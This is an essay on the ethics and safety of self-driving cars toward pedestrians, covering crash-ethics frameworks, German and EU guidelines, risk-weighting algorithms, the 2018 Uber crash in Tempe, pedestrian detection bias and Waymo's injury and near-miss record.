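Seventeen experts appealed to the number of lives at stake. Ten thought obeying the rules of the road was most important, and ten referred to who was responsible or had accepted the risk. Eight relied on the consent argument in the boulder case and would not give it up. One said the occupant "has decided to take the risk of traveling" and the pedestrian had not. Another applied this even to children in the car, because their parents had accepted the danger for them, which is a very broad view of consent. Five would have considered whether the potential victims were good people. Only three insisted on protecting the occupant in all circumstances, although one of them had heard from several companies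 that the people inside the vehicle must survive.

The experts disagreed about pedestrians who break the rules. One would have programmed the car to hit the person who was "doing something illegal". Another called the idea of jaywalking unethical because it "strips people of their own public space". The second expert's position is stronger, at least for ordinary driving. The usual penalty for crossing in the wrong place is a fine, if anything, and the people most likely to step out without looking include small children. Fault may reasonably affect who pays after a crash without affecting how much the car does to avoid one.

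The interviewers asked each expert different follow-up questions, so the counts show which reasons came up but not whether these experts care more about numbers than about rules. Most of the experts worked in Western countries.

### The German and EU texts

Germany's transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) to draw up guidelines. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, chaired it, and its fourteen members included executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, the president of the motorists' club ADAC and the chairman of the national consumer federation. None represented an organisation of pedestrians, cyclists or crash victims. Its report paved the way for Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving, according to *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*.

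Rule 9 concerns accidents that the car can no longer avoid. It bans distinctions by age, gender or physical or mental constitution and bans offsetting victims against one another, but it allows "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries". Under its last sentence, which matters most to pedestrians, people who take part in creating the risks of traffic "must not sacrifice non-involved parties".

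The Ethics Commission drew on a 2006 ruling in which Germany's constitutional court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others. It thought software was different in one respect, because nobody knows who the victims will be when the car is programmed. It compared this with vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who they will be. So a manufacturer may program a car to reduce the number of victims, provided this lowers the risk to every road user equally. A program that cut total deaths by moving danger from passengers to pedestrians would not meet that condition.

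Yet the members also thought that nobody has a duty to die for strangers, and that protecting oneself does not automatically rank below protecting others. They discussed a car on a hillside road that can either drive off a cliff with its occupant or head towards children playing ahead. Rule 9 seems to protect the children, while the view that nobody must sacrifice themselves seems to protect the occupant. The members conclude in rule 8 that nobody can program such a choice in a way that is beyond ethical question. They also failed to agree on what a car should do when several people are already in danger and it can save only some.

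The experts who wanted to save the greater number are closer to the German position than Milford and colleagues suggest. They describe the two as directly opposed, but rule 9 allows general programming to reduce injuries. They also read the guideline as assigning more risk to a pedestrian who crosses on red. None of the twenty rules mentions such a pedestrian, and it is debatable whether he counts as "involved" in generating the risk.

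An EU expert group went further in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020). Its Recommendation 5, "Redress inequalities in vulnerability among road users", rests on a ratio of harm to exposure. If, hypothetically, cyclists accounted for 4 per cent of the hours people spend on the road and 10 per cent of the deaths, their ratio would be 2.5. If car occupants accounted for 70 per cent of the hours and 49 per cent of the deaths, theirs would be 0.7. The group suggests that manufacturers could calibrate cars to narrow the gap, for example by making them slow down near cyclists and leave more room.

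The group required that the car reliably detect the people it favours, that their ratio really be high, and that the total harm to any other category of road user not rise above its present level. The group wrote that this extra caution "would not amount to giving greater value to the safety of cyclists", and described it as correcting inequalities that human drivers partly cause.

The EU group also thought cars might take more care around children, wheelchair users and visually impaired people, which seems to conflict with the German ban on distinctions by age or physical constitution. The two are compatible if a car gives a child more room in ordinary driving and ignores her age once a crash is certain. But the group doubts that anyone can pinpoint the moment when managing risk turns into a dilemma.

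Its recommendation 1 sets a minimum that is easier to test. No category of road user should face more risk than under conventional driving, and this applies to each new model or update separately. EU law is looser. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), on approving fully automated vehicles, defines unreasonable risk by the "overall level of risk" for occupants and other road users. On that wording, a large safety gain for passengers could offset a small loss for pedestrians. But according to Comenius Blog's *Top priority*, the regulation also forbids manufacturers to put lives inside the vehicle ahead of lives outside it.

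### Ethical Valence Theory, step by step

Evans and colleagues propose Ethical Valence Theory, a procedure that a car could run. It treats every road user as having a claim on the car not to suffer harm.

1. The software checks each available action against three duties, which are to keep passengers from harm, to keep other road users from harm and to obey traffic law. If every action breaches a duty, the ethical procedure starts. Otherwise the car plans its route as usual.
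2. For each action, the software estimates the harm to each person. It multiplies the person's change of speed in the crash by a factor for physical vulnerability. It also allows for the car not going exactly where it aims, with an 80 per cent chance of success in the example.
3. It ranks the road users by "valence", meaning how far society accepts that the car should protect them. In the sample ranking, young pedestrians come first, followed by old pedestrians, young passengers, old passengers, adult pedestrians and adult passengers.
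4. It applies a "moral profile" that the designers have chosen. Under risk-averse altruism, the car protects the highest-ranked person unless its own passengers would face severe risk. Under threshold egoism, it protects its passengers unless someone ranked above them would face severe risk.

Evans and colleagues use an example in which a car carrying a young passenger and two adults must hit an oncoming car, a young pedestrian or a wall. They ran the example at two speeds.

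| Moral profile | At 54 km/h | At 27 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse altruism | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| Threshold egoism | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

At the higher speed, hitting the wall would push the passengers' injuries past the limit for severe injury, so the altruistic car hits the pedestrian instead. Hitting the pedestrian would also pass the limit, so the egoistic car hits the wall. Both choices are the opposite of what a buyer who knew only the profiles' names would expect. At the lower speed, neither crash passes its limit, so the altruistic car protects the pedestrian and the egoistic car protects its passengers.

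In the slower crash, the egoistic car hits a young person at about 20 km/h to spare its belted passengers a collision with a wall at about 22 km/h. The model estimates the harm at 5.63 for the pedestrian and 6.07 for the passengers, so it barely accounts for the pedestrian's lack of protection. Evans and colleagues admit that their harm estimates are approximate and that ranking people conflicts with doctrines like the German one, though a designer could drop age and rank only by type of road user.

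### Probability times harm

Ethical Valence Theory applies only when a crash is unavoidable, but most of the danger that software distributes among road users arises earlier. In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, Goodall (2016) argues that ordinary driving involves ethical choices, such as where a car positions itself in its lane and how much room it leaves a pedestrian. He proposes treating all these choices as risk management. The software would list what could go wrong with each manoeuvre, multiply the probability of each event by its severity and compare the totals.

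Goodall takes an example from a Google patent. A car has stopped behind a truck that hides the traffic light, and moving into the left lane would give it a better view. The patent gives hitting a pedestrian a severity of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001 per cent, which makes a penalty of 1. A collision with an oncoming vehicle has a severity of 20,000 and a probability of 0.01 per cent, which makes a penalty of 2. Losing the camera's current view has a penalty of 1, the same as the risk to the pedestrian. All the crash and sensor penalties together come to 8, but if the car plans to turn right at the light, the disruption to its route adds 50. Goodall stresses that these are example values, which may never have been used in a car, but they show that a penalty for inconvenience can outweigh all the safety penalties combined.

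Official figures can also be used to weigh deaths against lost time. Goodall quotes US transport department values of $9.4 million for preventing a death and $13.30 for saving an hour of travel time, so one death equals about 707,000 hours. A fleet that lost 500 passenger-hours a day to needless stops would lose that many hours in under four years. Goodall warns against applying the $9.4 million figure when death is fairly certain, since the government uses it to prioritise safety improvements, not to set a price on killing someone. He suggests that the value of a life should rise steeply as death becomes more likely.

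The method helps injured people and bereaved families because investigators could ask for the calculation and trace why the car behaved as it did. It also avoids a problem with strict rankings. A car programmed to put avoiding other vehicles above almost everything else might accelerate for a 1 per cent chance of escape, when braking would have meant a mild collision.

Goodall worries mainly about who ends up with the risk. Another patent describes a self-driving car that, when between a large truck and a small car, moves away from the truck and closer to the small car. That may lower the total danger, but over millions of miles the drivers of small cars, who were not consulted, would have slightly more crashes.

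### A worked example

Invented numbers can illustrate the case of the man on the narrow street. A death counts as 1 unit of harm and lesser injuries as fractions. On path A, the car keeps its line and has a 20-in-a-million chance of hitting him, with a harm of 0.6, so his risk is 12 millionths of a unit. On path B, the car moves over, which cuts his risk to 2.4 millionths. But its own occupant and the occupant of the oncoming car then each face a risk of 5 millionths, from a 25-in-a-million chance of a crash with a harm of 0.2.

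| | Pedestrian | Own occupant | Oncoming occupant | Sum | Highest individual risk | Sum, pedestrian × 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 12 | 0.2 | 0 | 12.2 | 12 | 18.2 |
| Path B | 2.4 | 5 | 5 | 12.4 | 5 | 13.6 |

A car that minimises total harm takes path A. A car that protects the worst-off person, or that weights the pedestrian's risk by 1.5, takes path B. If a fleet met this situation a million times a year, path A would cause 12 units of harm a year to pedestrians and 0.2 to the car's occupants. Path B would cause 2.4 to pedestrians and 10 to the two sets of occupants combined. The totals are almost equal, so the paths differ almost entirely in who bears the harm.

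Each rule can go wrong. Minimising the sum takes no account of who bears the risk, and protecting the worst-off takes no account of how many others face greater risk as a result. With five people in the oncoming car, each at 5, path B would total 32.4 and protecting the worst-off would still mean choosing it, whereas the weighted sum would switch to path A (18.2 against 33.6). A fixed weight is also odd because it still favours the pedestrian on path B, where he is the safest of the three.

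Researchers at the Technical University of Munich combine such rules. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp's *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) aims at a fair distribution of risk, and its principles include minimising the total, giving priority to the worst-off and treating people equally. In simplified form, the cost of a path is:

cost = w₁ × (sum of everyone's risks) + w₂ × (differences between people's risks) + w₃ × (risk to the worst-off person)

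The software takes the path with the lowest overall score. Equality also favours path B, because the gaps between each pair of people add up to 24 for path A and 5.2 for path B. Equality alone would be a bad rule, because a path that put all three people at 12 would score a perfect 0. Romanova (2024), in *Elements of Legislation for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, notes that the group also proposes special parameters for less protected road users.

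### Scoring satisfaction from 0 to 1

Besides harm, software can score how well a car's behaviour satisfies each stakeholder. In *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Delft University of Technology use a scale from 0 (not at all satisfied) to 1 (fully satisfied). If any score drops below 0.7, the car looks for a new path.

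They simulated a car stuck behind a cyclist on a narrow two-way road. The policymaker's score falls as the car crosses the centre line. The cyclist's score falls when the car comes within 8 metres or follows closely for more than 5 seconds. The driver's score stays at 1 for the first 10 seconds of close following, then declines as 1/e^(0.2 × extra seconds), falling below 0.7 after almost 2 more seconds. Without the scores, the car followed the cyclist to the end and took 35 seconds. With them, it began to look for a way past at 11.5 seconds, crossed briefly into the other lane and finished in 18 seconds.

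The driver's impatience set off the overtaking. All three parties had the same 0.7 threshold, so a delay of a few seconds counted as much as a cyclist's safety. People in oncoming cars had no score and were considered only indirectly, through the policymaker's wish to keep the car in its lane. The trigger detects that somebody is dissatisfied, but Suryana and colleagues say it does not resolve conflicts between stakeholders.

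### Who sets the weights

In the worked example, the car changes paths once the pedestrian's weight exceeds about 1.02. If the manufacturer then gives the occupant a weight of 2, the car switches back to path A, by 18.4 to 18.6. A small adjustment that nobody outside the company would notice can therefore determine who is put in danger.

Some writers would let the passenger choose the setting, but that gives the decision to someone who benefits from it. Evans and colleagues would use research on public attitudes to rank road users and let designers choose the moral profile. In rule 12, the Ethics Commission wanted guidance on programming to be as transparent as possible and open to review by an independent body. The EU group wanted public deliberation.

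Chan, Dardashti and colleagues (2022), in *What Should AI See?*, tried asking the public. Their subject was an earlier step, when software decides what a camera image shows. If it gives a 60 per cent chance to empty street and 40 per cent to a dog, the usual rule picks the street. If missing the dog is twice as bad as a false alarm, the expected cost is 0.8 for "street" and 0.6 for "dog", so the software should pick the dog. The usual rule has a weight too, since it treats all mistakes as equally bad. (A car that fails to detect a person at all gives that person no weight, whatever its planner's settings.)

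Between June 2019 and November 2020, participants in an online survey by Chan and colleagues made 5,045 proposals for how serious different mistakes were. Answers given as a passenger differed significantly from answers given as a road user outside the car, and the difference affected how reliably the software would detect pedestrians close ahead. Public consultation therefore does not remove the conflict, because the result depends on which position people are asked to imagine. Chan and colleagues do not recommend using the survey's values in real cars.

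Better weights would not help much if the probabilities were wrong. Goodall imagines a car that is 90 per cent sure a pedestrian is ahead, puts the chance of her running into the road at 70 per cent, and is 98 per cent sure its blind spot is clear. Each figure is an estimate, and the harm depends on things the car may not know, such as her age. In the worked example, raising the chance of hitting the man from 20 to 21 in a million makes even the unweighted sum favour path B. With the pedestrian weighted at 1.5, the choice is less sensitive to such errors, and the chance would have to fall below 15 in a million to reverse it.

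Little is public about the weights in commercial cars, and the figures above come from patents, simulations and academic prototypes. Milford and colleagues cite 2016 press reports that Mercedes-Benz would put its occupants first, but the company disputed them, and they would not show the actual weights anyway. Some software may have no explicit weight, because it learned to drive from examples and any preference is spread through the network. Outsiders can still measure how such a car behaves, such as how much room it leaves a cyclist when a truck is coming the other way, but they would need many passes on many roads to distinguish a deliberate preference from chance.

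## How cars detect and respond to pedestrians

A car's software can only protect pedestrians if it recognises them and predicts their path, however much weight it gives to their safety. In the best-documented case where software did neither, the car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

At 9.58 pm on 18 March 2018, Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, about 110 metres from the nearest crosswalk. The road was dry and had street lighting. A Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own experimental self-driving system was approaching in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph. Rafaela Vasquez, a test operator, sat behind the wheel and was supposed to take over in an emergency.

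In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
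| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane and nowhere, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected her when she was more than 100 metres away, but each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions. Without them it could not calculate her speed, so it usually treated her as stationary. When it kept one classification long enough to predict her path, it predicted that she would travel along her lane, as vehicles and bicycles normally do, although she was walking across it.

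The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and the NTSB found that its design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". It assigned people near a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road, but assigned no goal to people elsewhere. It could still predict a crossing from someone's movement, but only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian. Uber knew that people cross away from crosswalks. It trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that did so, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers.

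The car also braked too late. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a very abrupt change in braking. When the software detected one, it withheld the brakes for a second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to act, but it did not alert her. Uber said it was worried that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently when it didn't need to. After that second, the car braked if the permitted braking could still prevent a crash. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

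That second probably made a large difference. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the software detected the emergency. Police estimated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it from 43 mph in about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but at far less than the actual 39 mph. If the software had predicted her path 2.6 seconds before impact, when it first classified her as a bicycle, the car could have stopped within Uber's own limits. By a similar calculation, it would have needed about 41 metres and had about 50.

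Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking while its system was driving, which left Vasquez as the main safeguard. She had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console, and she spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. She looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. But Uber had removed the second person from its test cars a few months earlier, which let it run more of them. Investigators also found no sign that anyone had checked the video of Vasquez at work.

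### The aftermath

The day after the crash, Tempe's police chief said it would have been difficult to avoid whether a person or a computer was driving, but her department later called it "entirely avoidable". The local prosecutor's office withdrew from the case because it had worked with Uber on a campaign against drunk driving. In March 2019, the neighbouring county's attorney found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

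Uber reached a confidential settlement with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks. They later filed a $10 million claim against the city over a brick-paved strip in the median, which looked like a footpath although signs prohibited crossing there. The settlement spared them a long lawsuit against Uber, but it meant no civil court examined the software on their behalf.

The NTSB gave the public a detailed account of the crash instead. It named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs as contributing factors. By law, nobody can use the report as evidence in a damages suit over the crash.

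Uber stopped testing everywhere the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission a week later. When it resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, it had made these changes:

- The software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed.
- It treated crossing the road as a possible goal for a pedestrian anywhere.
- It no longer withheld the brakes, and it braked hard even if it could only soften a collision.
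- Volvo's own safety systems stayed on.
- Two people rode in each car, and a camera sounded a chime when the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

Uber then simulated the Tempe crash with software from September 2018. The new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact, early enough to avoid her. The simulation was Uber's own, but it suggests that better software would have saved her with the same sensors. Uber made the changes after internal and external reviews and meetings with the NTSB. The family's settlement played no visible part in the changes. Uber sold the self-driving division to a rival, Aurora, in December 2020.

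### Detection parity

Herzberg's outline was unusual because she was on foot behind a bicycle. Children and people who use wheelchairs or walking frames also look different from the pedestrians in most training images. Detection parity means that a car detects people equally reliably whatever their skin tone, age, body type or mobility aid.

*Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), by Benjamin Wilson, Judy Hoffman and Jamie Morgenstern, is the best-known early test of whether detection models work equally well across skin tones. Crowd workers labeled pedestrians in a large collection of American dashboard-camera images as lighter-skinned or darker-skinned, and the researchers ran standard detection models on the images. The models were about five percentage points less accurate on average for darker-skinned pedestrians. Neither night-time conditions nor people being partly hidden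 explained the gap. The images contained several times as many lighter-skinned pedestrians, and the gap narrowed when the researchers gave the smaller group more weight in training.

Martim Brandão tested 24 leading methods for *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), and all of them missed children more often than adults. In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (2023), Xinyue Li, Zhenpeng Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on eight newer detectors, using more than 8,000 street images. The detectors' miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults and 7.5 points higher for people with darker skin than for those with lighter skin. The skin-tone gap grew in poor light. A revised version of the paper, *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2024), again found a gap of about 20 points for children, but skin tone was no longer among its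 main findings.

These results are dated, since they come from academic models and detectors have improved a great deal. But better training can only partly make up for one cause of the age gap, which is that children are smaller. A child 110 centimetres tall at 40 metres takes up about as much height in a camera image as an adult of 170 centimetres at 62 metres, so the software has fewer pixels to work with. Lidar helps in darkness because it supplies its own light, and it does not depend on the contrast between a face and the background. The skin-tone results therefore matter more for cars that rely on cameras alone.

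Researchers have published less evidence about wheelchair users. Jutta Treviranus, who directs a centre for inclusive design in Toronto, tested several models meant to guide automated vehicles through intersections. She used the example of a friend who propels her wheelchair backwards with her feet. The models would have driven on and hit her. After the developers trained them with more data on wheelchairs, they made the same mistake with greater confidence, presumably because they had learned from the extra examples that wheelchairs travel in the direction they face. So more data does not help if it contains only typical cases.

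Clothing can also prevent a car from detecting a pedestrian. In January 2025 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, reported night tests of automatic braking on three ordinary cars, using a dummy pedestrian. The Honda and the Mazda hit the dummy in most runs and performed poorly when it wore reflective strips like those on road workers' clothing. The Subaru avoided it in all but one run. All three cars were on sale at the time, so the problem extended beyond research models, and a better design already existed.

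It's unclear whether today's robotaxis have closed these gaps, partly because a gap can be measured as a difference or as a ratio. Suppose an old detector missed 20 per cent of adults and 40 per cent of children at some distance, and a new one misses 2 per cent and 4 per cent. The difference has shrunk from 20 points to 2 and children are much safer, but the car still misses them twice as often as adults. Manufacturers don't routinely publish results by group, so outsiders can't tell whether the gaps have closed in either sense. Bereaved families have proposed a parity test that would make manufacturers address this.

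### What happens if cars always stop

A car that reliably detects a pedestrian still has to decide whether to yield to her. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), the urban planning scholar Adam Millard-Ball analysed this as a game of chicken. The pedestrian can cross or wait, and the driver can stop or keep going. Each would rather go first, but both would much rather give way than collide. The pedestrian has far more to lose in a collision.

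The pedestrian's decision depends on how likely she thinks the driver is to stop. If V is the value to her of not waiting, H the harm of being hit and p the chance that the car fails to stop, she gains by crossing when:

V > p × H, or p < V/H

Say that saving ten seconds is worth 1 unit to her and a serious injury costs her a million. She should then cross only if the chance that the car won't stop is below one in a million. A human driver may be drunk, texting or simply aggressive, and she can't tell which. If she puts the chance at one in 10,000, crossing has an expected cost of 100 units and she waits. If a driverless car fails to stop only once in ten million times, the expected cost is 0.1 and she walks out. (These figures are only illustrative.)

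Millard-Ball concludes that pedestrians will be able to cross with impunity in front of cautious automated cars. That could make city centres much better places to walk. It could also make the cars so slow in town that people prefer to drive themselves, or lead cities to put up fences and fine people who step into the road.

The argument assumes that pedestrians know p and that it is always low. Neither is certain on a street that several companies' cars share with human drivers, and the companies can change p. In late 2024 Geoffrey Fowler, a *Washington Post* columnist, filmed Waymo cars repeatedly driving past him at a marked crosswalk in San Francisco. Pedestrians cannot easily exploit cars that behave this way.

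Because delays annoy passengers, a manufacturer may make its cars drive slightly aggressively, but this deters pedestrians only if they believe the car might not stop. If a car creeps forward at walking pace but always stops, people who see it every day will learn that it does. A car that might not stop puts people at risk to keep traffic moving. Both approaches are hardest on people who move slowly or can't see what the car is doing.

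### Jaywalking and who should adapt

Pedestrians could instead follow the rules, as Andrew Ng asked them to. His view has some merit, because even with an instant reaction, a car travelling at 30 mph on a dry road needs about 10 metres to stop, and no software can stop it in time for a person who steps out closer than that. Shared rules also make everyone's behaviour easier to predict, for pedestrians as well as cars.

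The people who most need protecting are often the least able to adapt. Small children, people with dementia and people who have been drinking will step into the road whatever the rules are. A company can also update a whole fleet within weeks, whereas retraining a city's pedestrians would take years. Relying on pedestrians to follow the rules can be fatal, as it was in Tempe, where Uber's software was least prepared for a person who broke them.

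The historian Peter Norton describes an earlier conflict over cars in American cities in *Street Rivals* (2007) and *Fighting Traffic* (2008). In the early twentieth century, people treated streets as public space, where they walked, traded and let children play. When cars began killing people in large numbers, newspapers and the public mostly blamed the drivers. Cities put up monuments to dead children and held parades that included bereaved mothers. In Cincinnati in 1923, more than 40,000 people signed a petition for a law that would have required cars to have devices limiting their speed to 25 mph.

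The petition alarmed car dealers, manufacturers and motoring clubs, who campaigned successfully against it. They then tried to shift the blame for crashes onto pedestrians. "Jay" was slang for a country bumpkin, so a "jaywalker" was someone who didn't know how to walk in a city. Motoring groups promoted the word, backed safety lessons that taught children to keep out of the road, and had Boy Scouts hand cards to people who crossed in the wrong place. An industry association offered newspapers a free service that turned their accident reports into articles, which tended to blame pedestrians. In 1925 Los Angeles adopted a traffic code that largely confined pedestrians to crosswalks, and other cities copied it.

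Norton's history shows that the rule came out of a contest that pedestrians and bereaved families lost. That doesn't prove the rule was bad for safety, but manufacturers can now reprogram their cars, which was not possible with drivers in the 1920s. Some places have also begun to loosen the rule. Since 2023, California's police have generally not been allowed to stop people for jaywalking unless there is an immediate danger of a collision, and New York City legalised it in 2024. Software that treats crossing between corners as an oddity would therefore be wrong about the law as well as about how people use the street.

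### Waymo's injury record

The strongest evidence on how driverless cars respond to pedestrians comes from Waymo, which publishes data on its crashes alongside an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta.

| Crashes with an injury, by type | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
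|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% fewer |
| Front-to-rear, between vehicles | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |

Waymo's cars have one pedestrian injury crash every 39 million miles, compared with one every 2.9 million for human drivers. Waymo also does better than the human benchmark in front-to-rear crashes, but the improvement is smallest there. That is roughly what one would expect, since its cars stop readily and people drive behind them.

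The benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for ordinary passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo weights it towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since busier districts have more crashes. It also raises the human drivers' injury crash count, because the federal government estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo counts all of its own injury crashes in which something touched the car, whoever was at fault.

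These choices make little difference to the result. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the expected number of pedestrian crashes would be about 63 instead of 93, and the reduction would be 89 per cent. Chance also matters because seven crashes is a small number, and a standard statistical interval runs from about 3 to 14. Even 14 crashes would be an 85 per cent reduction from 93. Including empty taxis slightly improves Waymo's overall figures because they have no passengers to injure, but it doesn't improve the pedestrian figures, because an empty taxi can hit a pedestrian just as easily as a full one.

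Outsiders have mostly supported Waymo's safety record. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed the 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026, and concluded that the company probably could not have prevented most of them. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo's cars over 25 million miles than for human drivers. Claims depend on who is liable, so they measure something different from crash counts.

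The more serious criticisms concern what the comparison covers. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the time of day, and the human average includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or speeding. For pedestrians, that average is a fair benchmark if a robotaxi replaces an average car, but less fair if it replaces a sober professional driver or a bus. Waymo says no public data allow a comparison with taxis or ride-hailing cars.

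Deaths are also too rare to compare. At the national rate Tesla quoted in 2016, one death for every 94 million miles, human drivers would have had about three fatal crashes over Waymo's total distance, so a count of one or two would prove little either way. Seven pedestrian injuries are far too few to show whether the cars detect children or wheelchair users less reliably than other people. The figures apply only to Waymo. Its competitors publish little or nothing about how far their cars drive, and no federal rule requires them to, so nobody can calculate the same rates for Tesla.

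### Near misses

Those figures leave out pedestrians who jump clear of a car and aren't hurt. CNN (2026) searched police reports, calls for service and city council records for such events, and in June reported hundreds of incidents in which everyday situations had confused Waymo cars. Federal and state rules do not require the company to track near misses fully. According to SFist's *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (2026), many of the complaints came from San Francisco and described close calls with cyclists, schoolchildren, crossing guards and wheelchair users. One cyclist is suing over brain and spinal injuries after colliding with Waymo vehicles that she says were blocking a bike lane.

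Waymo replied that it completes more than half a million rides a week and that these incidents are a tiny fraction of them. Hundreds of reports among tens of millions of rides is a low rate, but it is also an undercount, because most people who are frightened at a crosswalk don't file a report. The investigation can't show that Waymos frighten pedestrians more often than human drivers do, because nobody collects complaints about human drivers in the same way. An older survey has the same problem. In 2024, NBC Bay Area asked 30 San Francisco school crossing guards about the previous year, and nearly a quarter said that a Waymo had almost hit them. Without knowing how many would say the same of human drivers, we can't tell whether that share is unusually high.

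A dispute in San Francisco shows how hard a single near miss is to judge. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Ben Fisher was crossing Sanchez Street with his two-year-old daughter on 28 August 2026 when he saw her fall just as a Waymo moved off from a stop sign. He rushed forward and put her pushchair between her and the car, which stopped about 13 feet (4 metres) away. Fisher said his child "could have very easily been killed". Waymo said that its sensors had detected them both and that the car had stopped before he moved the pushchair.

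The car's recordings would probably settle the order of events, but Waymo holds them. Even if the company is right, Fisher had no way of knowing that the car would stay where it was. He saw the signal meant to show pedestrians that it was yielding, but he didn't trust it with his daughter's life, which seems reasonable for a parent with a second or two to decide. Waymo said it was still working on how its cars communicate their movements to people around them. Human drivers do this now, imperfectly, with their faces and raised hands, and pedestrians would need to trust a light on the roof as much.

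Stopping isn't always the safe choice. In November 2025, a Waymo in Scottsdale, Arizona, stopped on the foot of a teenage passenger who was getting out. According to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, it stayed there until emergency crews lifted the car. A human driver who heard the passenger scream would probably have rolled forward a few inches.

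### Children near schools

On 23 January 2026, at about 8.30 am, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old who was crossing midblock in a school zone in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. The car was empty, having just dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school and turned into 24th Street, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). NHTSA (2026) noted that it was drop-off time and that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby.

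Waymo said that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If so, the impact had less than a fifth of the energy it would have had with an attentive driver. But that comparison takes the car's speed when the child appeared as given. A careful parent who saw a crossing guard and a row of double-parked cars might already have been driving at 10 mph. Mobileye's old commitment to pass parked vehicles slowly enough to stop for a child who runs out would also have required the software to slow down in advance. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough for the setting.

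Self-driving cars have had a longer-running problem with school buses. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading with its red lights flashing, because children may cross in front of it. Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that by late January 2026, Texas officials had documented at least 19 incidents that school year in which Waymos illegally passed stopped buses. Atlanta's schools knew of six, according to CBS News. Waymo updated its software in the autumn of 2025, but the Austin school district counted five more incidents in November, and Waymo recalled the software in December.

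On 12 January, after that recall, a Waymo in Austin passed a bus that was loading students, one of several such incidents according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that in one case the car stopped correctly, but then other vehicles drove past the bus, and the car asked a remote assistant whether it was "a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car went ahead.

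The software's first response was right. It then broke the law because of a human's mistaken answer and the example of human drivers, who had already broken the same law in front of it. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time, CNN found, and doesn't require them to hold a US driving licence. A safety group that asked only about sensors and software would have missed this weakness, which lies in who answers the car's questions, what they can see and how quickly they have to reply.

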